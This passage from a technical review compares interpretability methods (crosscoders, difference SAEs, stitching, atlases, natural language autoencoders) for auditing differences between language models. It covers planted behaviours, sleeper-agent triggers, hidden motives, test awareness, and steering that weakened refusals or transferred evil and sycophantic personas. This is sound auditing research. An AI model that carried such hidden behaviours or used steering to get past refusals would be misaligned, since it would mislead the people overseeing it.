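The partitions are the same size, but the crosscoder used them very differently. It covered DINO well, largely through the blocks reserved for DINO, and missed almost half of CLIP's dictionary. The paper leaves open whether CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. The 5 percent are blocks from CLIP's own dictionary that fire like blocks the crosscoder reserved for DINO, so CLIP probably represents something similar. An auditor could run this check on language models by looking for each reserved latent in a separate SAE trained on the other model, although some latents would fail to match because of differences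 between SAEs.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested whether a reserved partition captures a known difference in behaviour. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools in a fixed format. The two models share an architecture, so the test doesn't depend on aligning tokens. The team trained 36 dedicated crosscoders, reserving 3, 5 or 10 percent of the latents for each model, and 12 standard ones.

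They steered the trained model with different sets of latents and measured the gain in how often it named a correct tool:

| Latents steered | Best gain with few latents | Best gain with any number |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated crosscoder, exclusive | 65 points (1 latent) | 65 points (1 latent) |
| Dedicated crosscoder, shared | 47.5 points (5 latents) | 62.5 points (38 latents) |
| Standard crosscoder | 57.5 points (2 latents) | 70 points (33 latents) |

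A single exclusive latent did as well as dozens of others, which would help an auditor. But the shared latents could produce almost the same gain, so the partition didn't contain the whole difference. The standard crosscoder's best result was slightly better, and the two designs performed equally well across all the matched settings. All the figures are inflated because each is the best of many settings on the same 40 prompts, and most of the margins of error are between 15 and 20 points.

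Shportko and colleagues conclude that the partition concentrates what is most specific to one model but does not collect everything specific to it. Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoders raised its rate of correct tool names from 0 to 6.8 percent without any training, which they take as a sign that some of the ability is present in the shared latents. The gain was 6.1 points in the dedicated crosscoders and 8.9 in the standard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

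### Llama and Qwen

The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B produced the best-known latents. One in Qwen's partition fires on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment feature because of its effect under steering. Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989 in Chinese history. When the researchers suppressed the latent, Qwen described the protests and the use of the military against them, and when they strengthened it, Qwen defended the government's actions. Narrower latents concern Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. Strengthening these made Qwen give the government's views when asked "What's on your mind?"

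Llama's partition contained a latent for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the latent set to half its maximum natural strength, Llama named the United States as a leader in one field after another. Suppressing the latent had no clear effect.

The researchers measured these effects by asking the models 30 questions at many steering strengths and having Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. Each latent strongly changed the ratings in its own model but hardly changed them in the other, and the text stayed coherent. Neither latent seems to represent propaganda or national pride in general. When Llama was steered with the American latent and asked to describe Italy, it described the United States.

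These results show what the latents do in their own models, but they are weaker evidence that the latents are exclusive to those models. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector in the other model, so steering that model requires a direction converted by the stitching map, with all the map's weaknesses. The narrower Qwen latents could also simply represent a topic rather than a position on it. Without any steering, Qwen answered a question about Hong Kong's democratic status by repeating the government's position, so a latent that only brought up Hong Kong's politics would make Qwen produce the same kind of text. Llama might have a similar latent for the topic and talk about it differently.

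The CCP latent is a more convincing case because suppressing it changed how Qwen treated a topic the user had already raised. Jiralerspong and Bricken still claim only that Llama has no matching linear direction, not that it lacks the concept.

### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model

The second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. One latent exclusive to GPT-OSS concerns refusals to reproduce copyrighted works. Steering it in one direction made the model refuse less often, and steering it in the other made it raise copyright concerns about harmless requests. When the refusals were weakened, the model's text became much less coherent and was mostly invented, so it did not give access to the copyrighted works.

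The difference over copyright is the most useful discovery for the method's main purpose, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about it. They had expected the political latents from earlier research on subjects that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss. In ordinary use, GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted material, while DeepSeek's model tries to comply.

A second GPT-OSS latent fires on references to OpenAI. Strengthening this latent made the model describe itself as ChatGPT, but the model did so reliably only after its text had begun to become incoherent.

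In DeepSeek's model, the researchers found another CCP latent that worked much like Qwen's. Anthropic's post presents this as confirming that the method consistently identifies similar behaviours across models. But DeepSeek's model is a version of Qwen3-8B, so the two probably inherited much of this behaviour from a common source. The result shows that the method can find the behaviour again in a closely related model when the comparison model is different.

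All the highlighted latents have the top exclusivity score, but so do latents for hiking trails and leap years. The steering results and the observed difference between the models on copyright are therefore stronger evidence than the score.

### Eight latents out of 26,000

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents their method marks as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method for screening and separately checking anything it finds. In their own search, a language model labelled the reserved latents, then flagged those whose labels suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content. The researchers examined and steered some of the flagged latents.

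| Model | Reserved latents that fire | With a clear label | Flagged | Highlighted after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The two crosscoders reserved about 26,000 latents between them. The search flagged 1,063 of these, and the researchers highlighted the 8 clearest cases. Some of the other flagged latents may also reflect real differences, but many look like false positives. Sexual content accounts for 40 percent of Llama's flagged latents and violence for another 27 percent, and there is no obvious reason for either to be exclusive to Llama.

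Several subjects appear in both partitions. Qwen and Llama each have "exclusive" latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model both have them for a similar list of subjects. When the researchers prompted the models on these subjects, both models in each pair refused in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. This is possible, but the dedicated design would also create such pairs whenever a feature common to both models fails to get a shared latent and is instead learned separately in each model's reserved latents.

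No such duplicates turned up for the political latents. None of Llama's exclusive latents concerned alignment with the Chinese government, and none of Qwen's promoted American exceptionalism.

### Would another run find the same latents?

Separately trained SAEs often learn different latents, and the dedicated crosscoder has the same weakness. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with two further seeds and with smaller reserved partitions, and listed which latents reappeared:

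| Subject of the latent | Standard, one run | 1% reserved, one run | 3% reserved, one run | 5% reserved, three seeds | All five dedicated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

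This is why the paper gives two figures for American exceptionalism. The main text reports two out of three, counting only the three seeds at 5 percent. The discussion of limitations reports four out of five, counting all five dedicated runs, and Anthropic's post uses that figure. Two out of three is the relevant figure for an auditor who has settled on a partition size, but three runs are too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

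Even the CCP latent's count of "five out of five" depends on reading the labels generously. One run's label mentions the communist governments of both China and North Korea, while another's covers authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones. The researchers matched latents across runs by subject, which doesn't show that each latent would have the same effect when used for steering.

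The random seed mattered about as much as the crosscoder's design. With 5 percent reserved, three runs with different seeds found nine, four and five politically relevant latents. These counts include some rarer subjects, such as the South China Sea and the origins of COVID-19. The featured results come from the run that found nine. The standard crosscoder and the dedicated one with 1 percent reserved each found two.

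The standard crosscoder's two latents ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. An auditor would have missed both by reading only the 1,310 most extreme latents, the size of the 1 percent partition, but would have found both by reading about 6,550, as many as the 5 percent design reserves. The dedicated design still found more specific latents in its best run, which is some evidence in its favour, but one standard run is a weak basis for comparison.

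### The price of high recall

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept false positives in exchange for higher recall, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. This is sensible if the checks take little effort and can distinguish dangerous features from harmless ones.

The method needs a moderate amount of computing. Collecting the activations for one pair of models took three H100 processors about a day, and training each crosscoder took one processor another day. Labelling and scoring the latents then took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment. The exclusivity score needs 66 generated texts per latent (three prompts, eleven settings including no steering, and two models), or a manageable 40,000 or so texts for the 602 flagged latents in the Llama–Qwen comparison. Human time is scarcer, and examining those 602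 latents at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours.

Extra runs raise the chance of finding a particular latent. If each run independently had a two-in-three chance of finding it, three runs would find it at least once 96 percent of the time. However, the auditor would then have up to three times as many flagged latents to examine.

High recall in the crosscoder also doesn't guarantee high recall in the audit. Suppose the crosscoder learns 80 percent of the important differences, 80 percent of those get clear labels, and the flagging step catches 80 percent of what remains. The audit would find 51 percent of the important differences. Flagging is a particular concern because it looks for harmful subject matter. A latent that responds to an innocent-looking trigger, like the tag in Anthropic's sleeper agent, might get a harmless-sounding label and not be flagged. Nobody has measured the method's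 recall on real models, because that would require a full list of the differences.

Steering can't remove most of the false positives either. A latent for violent content may change what Llama writes even if Qwen has an equivalent, so a successful steering test shows only that the latent matters in its own model. Giving both unsteered models the same prompts is an easier first check. It would quickly rule out many of the duplicated safety latents, where the models behave alike, while keeping the copyright latent, where they differ. It could also discard a real difference that ordinary prompts don't trigger, so an auditor worried about hidden behaviour would need to include the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

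## Differences that joint dictionaries miss, and what other methods find

Many of the latents that a dedicated crosscoder flags don't correspond to real differences. A joint dictionary can also fail to learn a latent for a real difference. Training rewards a latent only for the reconstruction error it removes, so small, rare changes are the easiest to miss.

Suppose finetuning adds a component of length 0.3 to a model's activations on 1 token in 1,000. Without a latent for that component, a dictionary's squared error rises by 0.09 on those tokens, or 0.00009 per token on average. Lacking a latent for a feature that both models represent with length 1 on 1 token in 100 adds an average of 0.02 per token, about 220 times as much. Crosscoders trained on a base model and its finetuned version have left about 12 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, which means that many shared features still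 compete for latents. Yet a small change in the activations can have a large effect on what the model writes.

A crosscoder's latents can also miss a small change that is present in every activation. If finetuning adds the same vector to every activation, the crosscoder can absorb that vector into its constant offset for the finetuned model, where an auditor who reads only the latents won't see it.

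### A loss for the difference

Kassem and colleagues built Delta-Crosscoder to find small changes after narrow finetuning, in which all the training examples concern much the same thing. It is a BatchTopK crosscoder with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| \left(x^B - x^A\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^B - d_i^A\right) \right\|^2$$

The first bracket is the actual difference between the two models' activations, and the sum is the difference that the latents in the set $N$ predict. If $N$ contained every latent, the term would equal the squared difference between the two models' reconstruction errors, leaving out constant offsets. When the dictionary misses a feature that both models represent identically, the two errors are the same and cancel. The term therefore penalizes missed changes while ignoring the shared features that dominate the ordinary loss.

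In the actual design, $N$ contains only 80 percent of the latents. The other 20 percent are designated as shared and can't help predict the difference. Each group has its own budget, so a latent for a rare change doesn't have to outrank the shared latents to fire. The published settings list a base budget of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for the shared latents. The difference term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights damaged the reconstruction.

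The training text is also meant to amplify the change. Kassem and colleagues drew 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the finetuned model answer the rest, and ran each prompt with its answer through both models. The finetuned model's answers may contain traces of what it learned, even if nobody knows what to ask about. These conversations supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, chat logs and, by default, the finetuning data. An auditor may not have the finetuning data, but the leading latents were similar when it was left out in two test settings.

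### Ten models with planted behaviours

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had finetuned to have a known peculiarity. For each one, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to the finetuned model, steered with them, and read the passages that activated them most strongly.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Effect of steering with the leading latents |
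|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking or a vote on abortion in Kansas | 2 Llama | One latent made even the base model assert the false fact |
| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or sport, which also causes wider misbehaviour | 3 Llama, 3 Qwen | One latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals |
| Giving hints about the word "gold" without revealing it | 1 Gemma | One latent made the model cautious and another made it talk in riddles, but neither produced the word |
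| A love of cats, learned from sequences of numbers | 1 Qwen | Weak effects, except when the prompt asked about favourite animals |

By this test, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 did so in four, and one with a budget of 200 in five according to the paper's results or four according to its discussion. The other three crosscoders all missed the harmful-advice latents in the Llama models. This is good evidence that the usual training objective overlooks differences that a dictionary of the same size could represent.

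The paper reports these results as false-positive rates of 0 percent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60 percent for the others. But it counts a false positive whenever a method finds no relevant latent in a model, which is normally called a false negative. A false positive usually means a selected latent that has nothing to do with the finetuning. Kassem and colleagues say that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three latents caused the behaviour. If that held for all ten models, 20 of the 30 selected latents would be false positives in the usual sense, so the rate would not be 0 percent. This matters little when there are only three latents to check.

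Inspecting three latents works when finetuning has planted one behaviour. A real finetuned model may have dozens of changes, and the experiments don't show how many would appear among the top three of roughly 14,000 non-shared latents. Even for a single behaviour, a dictionary of about 114,000 latents split the change across about six related latents. The method selects only latents associated more strongly with the finetuned model, so it isn't designed to find what finetuning removed. The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for when they judged whether a latent was relevant.

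Kassem and colleagues tested for false positives more directly with a null test, training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the steering and passage checks, so the method produced no false positives in this test.

However, the test was easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the difference term's target is zero and training pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together. A harder test would compare a model with a copy trained further on ordinary text, because the two models' activations would differ even with no planted behaviour.

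The margin between the null test and a real finding also seems narrow. In a run without finetuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, which would be a relative decoder norm of 0.525. Its shorter decoder vector would then be about 90 percent as long as the longer one, so the usual cut-offs would label the latent shared. Delta-Crosscoder can evidently find latents that matter to a finetuned behaviour but are not exclusive to the finetuned model.

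### Does an audit need a joint dictionary?

Several other methods look for differences between models or carry interpretations from one model to another. Only some of them work across architectures:

| Method | What it compares | Different architectures? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | Average activations on the first tokens of random text | No |
| Difference SAE | Activations of two models, token by token | No |
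| Stitching | Directions in one model and their images in another | Possible, but the main tests stay within model families |
| Feature atlas | A new model and a set of features labelled beforehand | Yes |
| Common activation interface | Activations of several models in one shared space | Yes, if the models pass a compatibility test |
| Natural language autoencoder | Written descriptions of activations | Yes, with one per model or a map between models |

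The activation difference lens is the simplest of these methods. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through a model and its finetuned version. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They steered the finetuned model with the average difference. They also inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat words, to see which words came out. For a model finetuned on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", although the random texts had nothing to do with baking.

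An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been finetuned for. With five further queries, it identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 queries. The lens needs no dictionary, and it finds the kind of constant shift that a crosscoder's offsets can hide.

Delta-Crosscoder matched but did not beat the lens in Kassem and colleagues' comparison. A grading model scored how well it could infer the finetuning's purpose from five passages and two steered answers. The scores were comparable for false facts and harmful advice, both methods had perfect scores on the hidden word, and the lens did better on the love of cats. The lens had the advantage of an agent that could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder benefited because the researchers had already selected the latents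 its grader saw and some of the passages may have come from the finetuning data.

Both methods have been shown to work mainly on models that are unusually easy to audit. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that mixing one part of ordinary text into ten parts of finetuning data greatly weakened the traces. With equal parts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models made by the same kinds of narrow finetuning, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would work on a model finetuned on varied data.

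### Dictionaries of differences

A difference SAE can separate the changes that the lens combines into a few average vectors. It is an ordinary SAE trained on $x^B - x^A$, so it uses no latents for what the two models represent identically.

Some of the researchers who diagnosed the L1 crosscoder's artifacts trained an SAE on the difference between the activations of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and measured how closely the output then matched the chat model's. The difference SAE closed 88 percent of the gap, compared with about 60 percent for a crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82 percent. The test favours the difference SAE because it is trained on the same difference that the test adds, but this difference is also what an auditor wants to explain.

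A crosscoder still provides information that a difference SAE loses. If a feature has length 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, subtraction leaves a length of 1, the same as for a new feature of length 1. A crosscoder's two decoder vectors can in principle distinguish these cases. Delta-Crosscoder combines the two approaches, since its extra loss makes the non-shared latents act much like a difference SAE. Kassem and colleagues did not include a difference SAE among their baselines, so it isn't clear how much the rest of the crosscoder adds.

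### Carrying features to another model

Subtraction requires activations of equal width in the same coordinates. For other pairs of models, researchers can fit a linear map between the activations, a method called stitching. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a map in each direction at once and penalized the two maps for failing to undo each other. They used pairs of different-sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families.

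The maps can transfer an entire SAE from a small model to a larger one. One map converts the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, the SAE encodes and reconstructs it, and the other map converts the reconstruction back. Without further training, the transferred SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. But SAE training on Pythia-160M needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to explain around 90 percent of the variance when it started from the transferred SAE.

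Part of the weakness is geometric, because an SAE carried from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B can write to at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. A transferred SAE can help an auditor look for known features in a larger model, but it can't supply features that only the larger model has. Transferred steering directions for changing the language of Gemma's answers worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

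*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used a similar map across model families, linking Gemma-2-2B to new models that included GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1. The atlas is an SAE for Gemma-2-2B whose latents already have labels. The researchers ran the same texts through Gemma and a new model, kept only the strongest response of each latent or neuron to each text, and fitted a map between the two sets of responses. Keeping one value per text avoids having to align tokens, but it discards the response's position in the text.

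With the atlas, researchers can search a new model by concept without training a new SAE. A query for chess led to a unit in Llama 3.1 that responded to chess moves. Other matches were looser. A query for dreams led to units that responded to hallucination in one version of Llama and to falling asleep in another. Because the search ranks units by similarity, it returns a best match even when the new model doesn't represent the concept. A match can therefore suggest where to look for a shared feature without establishing that the two models have one.

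### An atlas with a place for what doesn't fit

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built an atlas that is a joint dictionary. They trained its 65,536 latents on four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then added a fifth. To add a model, they run the original four on the same text as the new model, compute the common code from the four models' activations, and fit a linear decoder from this code to the new model's activations. The new model needs no encoder because its activations never affect the code, whereas attaching a model to SharedSAE requires a new encoder as well as a decoder.

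They then train a second SAE to do the job of a reserved partition, but only on what the atlas's decoder fails to reconstruct. To test this method, they planted three behaviours in Mistral and in Qwen: promoting an invented dessert, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked latents by how much more strongly they fired on answers with the planted behaviour than on control answers. In all six runs, a latent for the planted behaviour ranked first in the second SAE. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a two-model crosscoder.

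The atlas did better than the two baselines, but an auditor reading the top 20 latents from any of the three methods would have found the behaviour. The ranking also requires answers that already display the behaviour, so the test doesn't show that the atlas would reveal a behaviour nobody had noticed. Wu and Che did not train the baselines on Qwen.

The second SAE can also contain features that all five models share but the atlas never learned, because the atlas failed to explain 31 to 53 percent of the variance even in the models it was trained on. For Qwen, the unexplained share was 53 percent when Qwen was one of the original four models and 73 percent when Wu and Che added it afterwards. The 20-point rise suggests that Qwen has structure the other models lack, but most of the unexplained variance was there in both cases.

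Wu and Che also found a group of Qwen latents for emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing the group reduced refusals on a set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent and left answers to unrelated prompts essentially unchanged. The latents therefore affect Qwen's answers, but whether they count as unusual depends on the four models Qwen was compared with. Wu and Che acknowledge that the latents might not have stood out in an atlas that included models trained more like Qwen.

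### One interface for many tools

The adapters in *One Adapter Pair per Model* also let researchers share tools other than an SAE between models. In one experiment, linear probes were trained on four models' activations to recognise nine properties of text, such as sentiment and toxicity. The probes worked almost as well on OLMo, which was not used to train them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four models.

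These results apply to models that had passed a compatibility test. The researchers fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the mapped activation for a text identified the matching one among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98 percent of the time. The other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, succeeded less than 5 percent of the time and were excluded.

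A model could fail the test because of the linear map, the chosen layer or a few very large activations, rather than because its features differ. Wu and Che attached a version of Mistral-7B to their atlas with moderate success, and SharedSAE includes a smaller Gemma-3. The interface is better suited to reusing tools than to finding differences, because it is trained to make the models' representations of the same text similar.

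### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that replaces the list of latents with text. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together and rewards closer reconstructions. The method explains activations from one model at a time, but an auditor could compare the explanations from two models.

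Anthropic tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been given a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the explanations, and in less than 3 percent with only other interpretability tools.

Explanations can describe combinations of ideas that no single latent captures. They can also be wrong, and Anthropic found some that mentioned phrases absent from the text. An auditor can check such details against the text, but claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

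A new model doesn't always need its own autoencoder. *One Adapter Pair per Model* took an autoencoder trained for Qwen2.5-7B and used adapters to feed it activations from five other models. A classifier trained on the autoencoder's explanations of Qwen2.5's activations predicted which of nine kinds of text each explanation came from. It was right 95 percent of the time for Qwen2.5 and 85 to 94 percent for the others. But for OLMo it recognised only 6 percent of the sentiment examples, although a probe in the common space recognised them well. The adapter or the autoencoder had lost or distorted that information, and an auditor reading fluent explanations might not notice.

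### Studying neurons directly

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, question whether interpretability needs learned dictionaries. They study neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presenting a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. One well-known image model seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent had one main job and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

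Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a judge model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text makes this test easy. A stricter test would require the judge to distinguish between passages on similar subjects, as Minder and colleagues did for crosscoder latents.

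Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and attributes the difference in results to newer models and better tools. The newer percentages also depend on what the researchers count as one job and how weak an activation must be before they ignore it.

If the Goodfire researchers are right, comparing a base model with its finetuned version becomes simpler. The finetuned model starts with the base model's neurons, so an auditor can compare each neuron before and after finetuning and avoid the artifacts of dictionary training. Unrelated models would still need matching. Cammarata reports that smaller networks have coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, so one-to-one pairing would have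 the same problem as it does with SAE latents. Small changes could also be difficult to analyze, because a narrow finetune might shift many neurons slightly, and Tigges and colleagues' descriptions are least precise when neurons fire weakly.

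## Whether safety-relevant features can be paired

Joint dictionaries have produced shared latents for geology, capital letters and the word "free". Auditors have more use for the few features that are relevant to how a model will behave, such as refusal, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and awareness of being tested. If one latent represented deception in both a well-studied model and a new one, an auditor could reuse its label, its alarm threshold and the results of earlier experiments on it.

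### What a reliable pair would need

If a pair is reliable, each model's encoder, used alone, should activate the latent on the same passages and not on similar-looking passages that lack the feature. This is harder to test for deception than for geology, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of exactly the same words.

| Feature | Should fire when | Should stay silent when | Suppressing it should make the model |
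|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines a dangerous request | A character in a novel declines an invitation | Comply more often |
| Deception | A speaker says something they know to be false | A speaker makes an honest mistake | Say fewer things it knows to be false |
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with a user's error | The model agrees with a user who is right | Correct the user more often |
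| Awareness of being tested | A scenario looks staged to tempt the model | An ordinary request happens to mention an exam | Treat the scenario as real |

Steering with the paired features should also have the same effect in both models, and a larger effect than steering with a random vector of the same length. Otherwise the pair is useful only for detection.

The pair should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with a different seed. Several of the political latents in Llama and Qwen did not, and a latent missing from one run in three is too unreliable to support a safety case.

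Finally, comparing a latent's strength across the two models requires a common scale. Strength has no natural unit, because a larger activation with a shorter decoder vector can produce the same output. For a latent that tracks lying, one remedy is to set each model's threshold so that the latent fires on the same small share of near misses, such as 1 in 1,000 honest mistakes, and then compare how many real lies it detects in each model.

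The last two conditions go beyond the five tests of sharing, and each published experiment checks only some of the conditions. For example, the refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma had sensible triggers and effects, but they were exclusive to the chat model and so had no partner.

### Carrying "evil" from Llama to Qwen

The most direct evidence comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who used shared latents to translate three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) from Llama-3.1-8B into Qwen3-8B. They started from persona vectors, which another team developed in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in one model's activations that strengthens one of these traits when researchers steer with it, and finding one requires no SAE or crosscoder.

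Call Llama's persona vector $v^A$. The method looks through the shared latents of a dedicated crosscoder and picks the ten whose Llama decoder vectors have the highest cosine similarity with $v^A$. It then averages the same ten latents' Qwen decoder vectors, using the similarities as weights:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i} \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \cos\left(d_i^A, v^A\right)$$

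Here $S$ is the set of ten latents. The last step rescales $v^B$ to the norm of $v^A$, which gives equal steering strength only if the two models' activations have about the same norm.

| Persona | Highest similarity to a latent | Subjects of the closest shared latents | Answers under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.35 | Torture, manipulation, attempts to bypass safety measures, fraud | Llama became dark and nihilistic, Qwen manipulative and predatory |
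| Hallucinating | 0.26 | Formal prose, corporate language, numbered lists, satirical news | Both invented Nobel Prize winners |
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | Narcissistic first-person writing, sarcasm, blog posts, offers of help | Both agreed with the user and flattered them to excess |

Jiralerspong and Bricken call this strong evidence that the crosscoder meaningfully aligns the two models. The similarities are far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among about 118,000 latents in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of around 0.07. They are also low enough to indicate that the translation involved more than looking up an existing crosscoder latent.

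The low similarities count against pairing, however. None of the ten latents closest to the sycophantic vector has a label that mentions flattery or agreement, and none of those closest to the hallucinating vector is about inventing facts, with the possible exception of one for satirical news. The direction transferred to Qwen was a blend of ten latents, mostly related to style. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a behavioural direction can transfer between model families, but it didn't find a sycophancy latent that both models share.

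The blend also reproduces each vector only partly. If the ten decoder vectors were perpendicular to one another, they would account for 73 percent of the evil vector's squared length, 62 percent of the sycophantic vector's and 54 percent of the hallucinating vector's. The real shares are probably lower, because some latents, such as those for torture and domination, are likely to overlap.

The published results are example answers, with no ratings over a larger set of prompts and no control direction. These gaps matter most for hallucination, because a strong push in almost any direction can make an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate. A push towards confident, formal prose might well produce a list of invented laureates. Of the three cases, the evil persona has the strongest evidence, because predatory answers are much harder to produce by accident.

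Three controls that take little extra work would make the result much stronger. The researchers could keep the weights but use the Qwen vectors from ten other shared latents. They could rebuild Llama's own vector from its ten latents and steer Llama with it, which would show how much is lost before the vector is translated to Qwen. They could also run the persona method directly on Qwen and measure the angle between Qwen's own sycophancy vector and the translated one.

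### A search for known concepts in four models

Ognev and colleagues searched for specific concepts in SharedSAE, their four-model dictionary. Browsing the strongest latents mostly turns up common words, so they started from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier interpretability papers. For each family, they wrote eight matched pairs of texts. A latent qualified only if it responded more to the texts with the concept in each of the four models, and they ranked the qualifying latents by their lowest response across the models. They then read the held-out passages that most strongly activated the top-ranked latent, and discarded it if those passages shared a topic rather than the concept.

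The second step is the important one. With 32,768 latents and eight pairs of texts, a great many latents will pass the first step by luck. (If each latent's response were random and independent across models, about 2,000 would come out positive in all four.) Most candidates failed the second step, and six latents survived:

| Latent | Number of different passages among its 50 strongest tokens |
|---|---|
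| Positive appraisal, in English and French | 38–43 |
| General negative affect | 30–32 |
| Hedging, such as "perhaps" and "may be" | 35–40 |
| The conditional, as in "it would seem" | 40–43 |
| Imperatives at the start of a sentence | 38–40 |
| Programming operations | 8–9 |

None of the six latents represents refusal, deception, sycophancy or awareness of being tested. The closest is the negative-affect latent, which the researchers found using texts about moral wrongdoing and texts about distress. It fires on words such as "terrible" and "harsh" in passages about wartime occupation, cancer and massacres. Because it fires on cancer as well as on atrocities, it responds to how bad something is, regardless of who or what caused it, rather than to wrongdoing specifically.

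The latent does, however, match well across models. When Ognev and colleagues attached three further models to the finished dictionary, the latent's activation strengths in those models correlated with those in the original four at 0.79 to 0.89. The method can evidently match fairly abstract features across model families once it finds them.

The failure to find a safety feature is weak evidence about larger models. All four models are base models, and the dictionary was trained on educational web pages. Such text contains few refusals, and base models have had no training that rewards flattering a user. Attaching the chat version of Llama didn't change this, because that test used the same kind of text and the dictionary was frozen, so it couldn't form a new latent for refusal.

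Ognev and colleagues also tested how well detectors transfer between models, which bears on what a safety pair could do. They took the best detectors for ten concepts in each model and read the same latents in the other models. The detectors kept at least 99 percent of their average precision, a score that reaches 1 when a detector ranks every true example above every false one. But they had scored only 0.15 to 0.43 in their original models, so they were weak detectors in the other models too.

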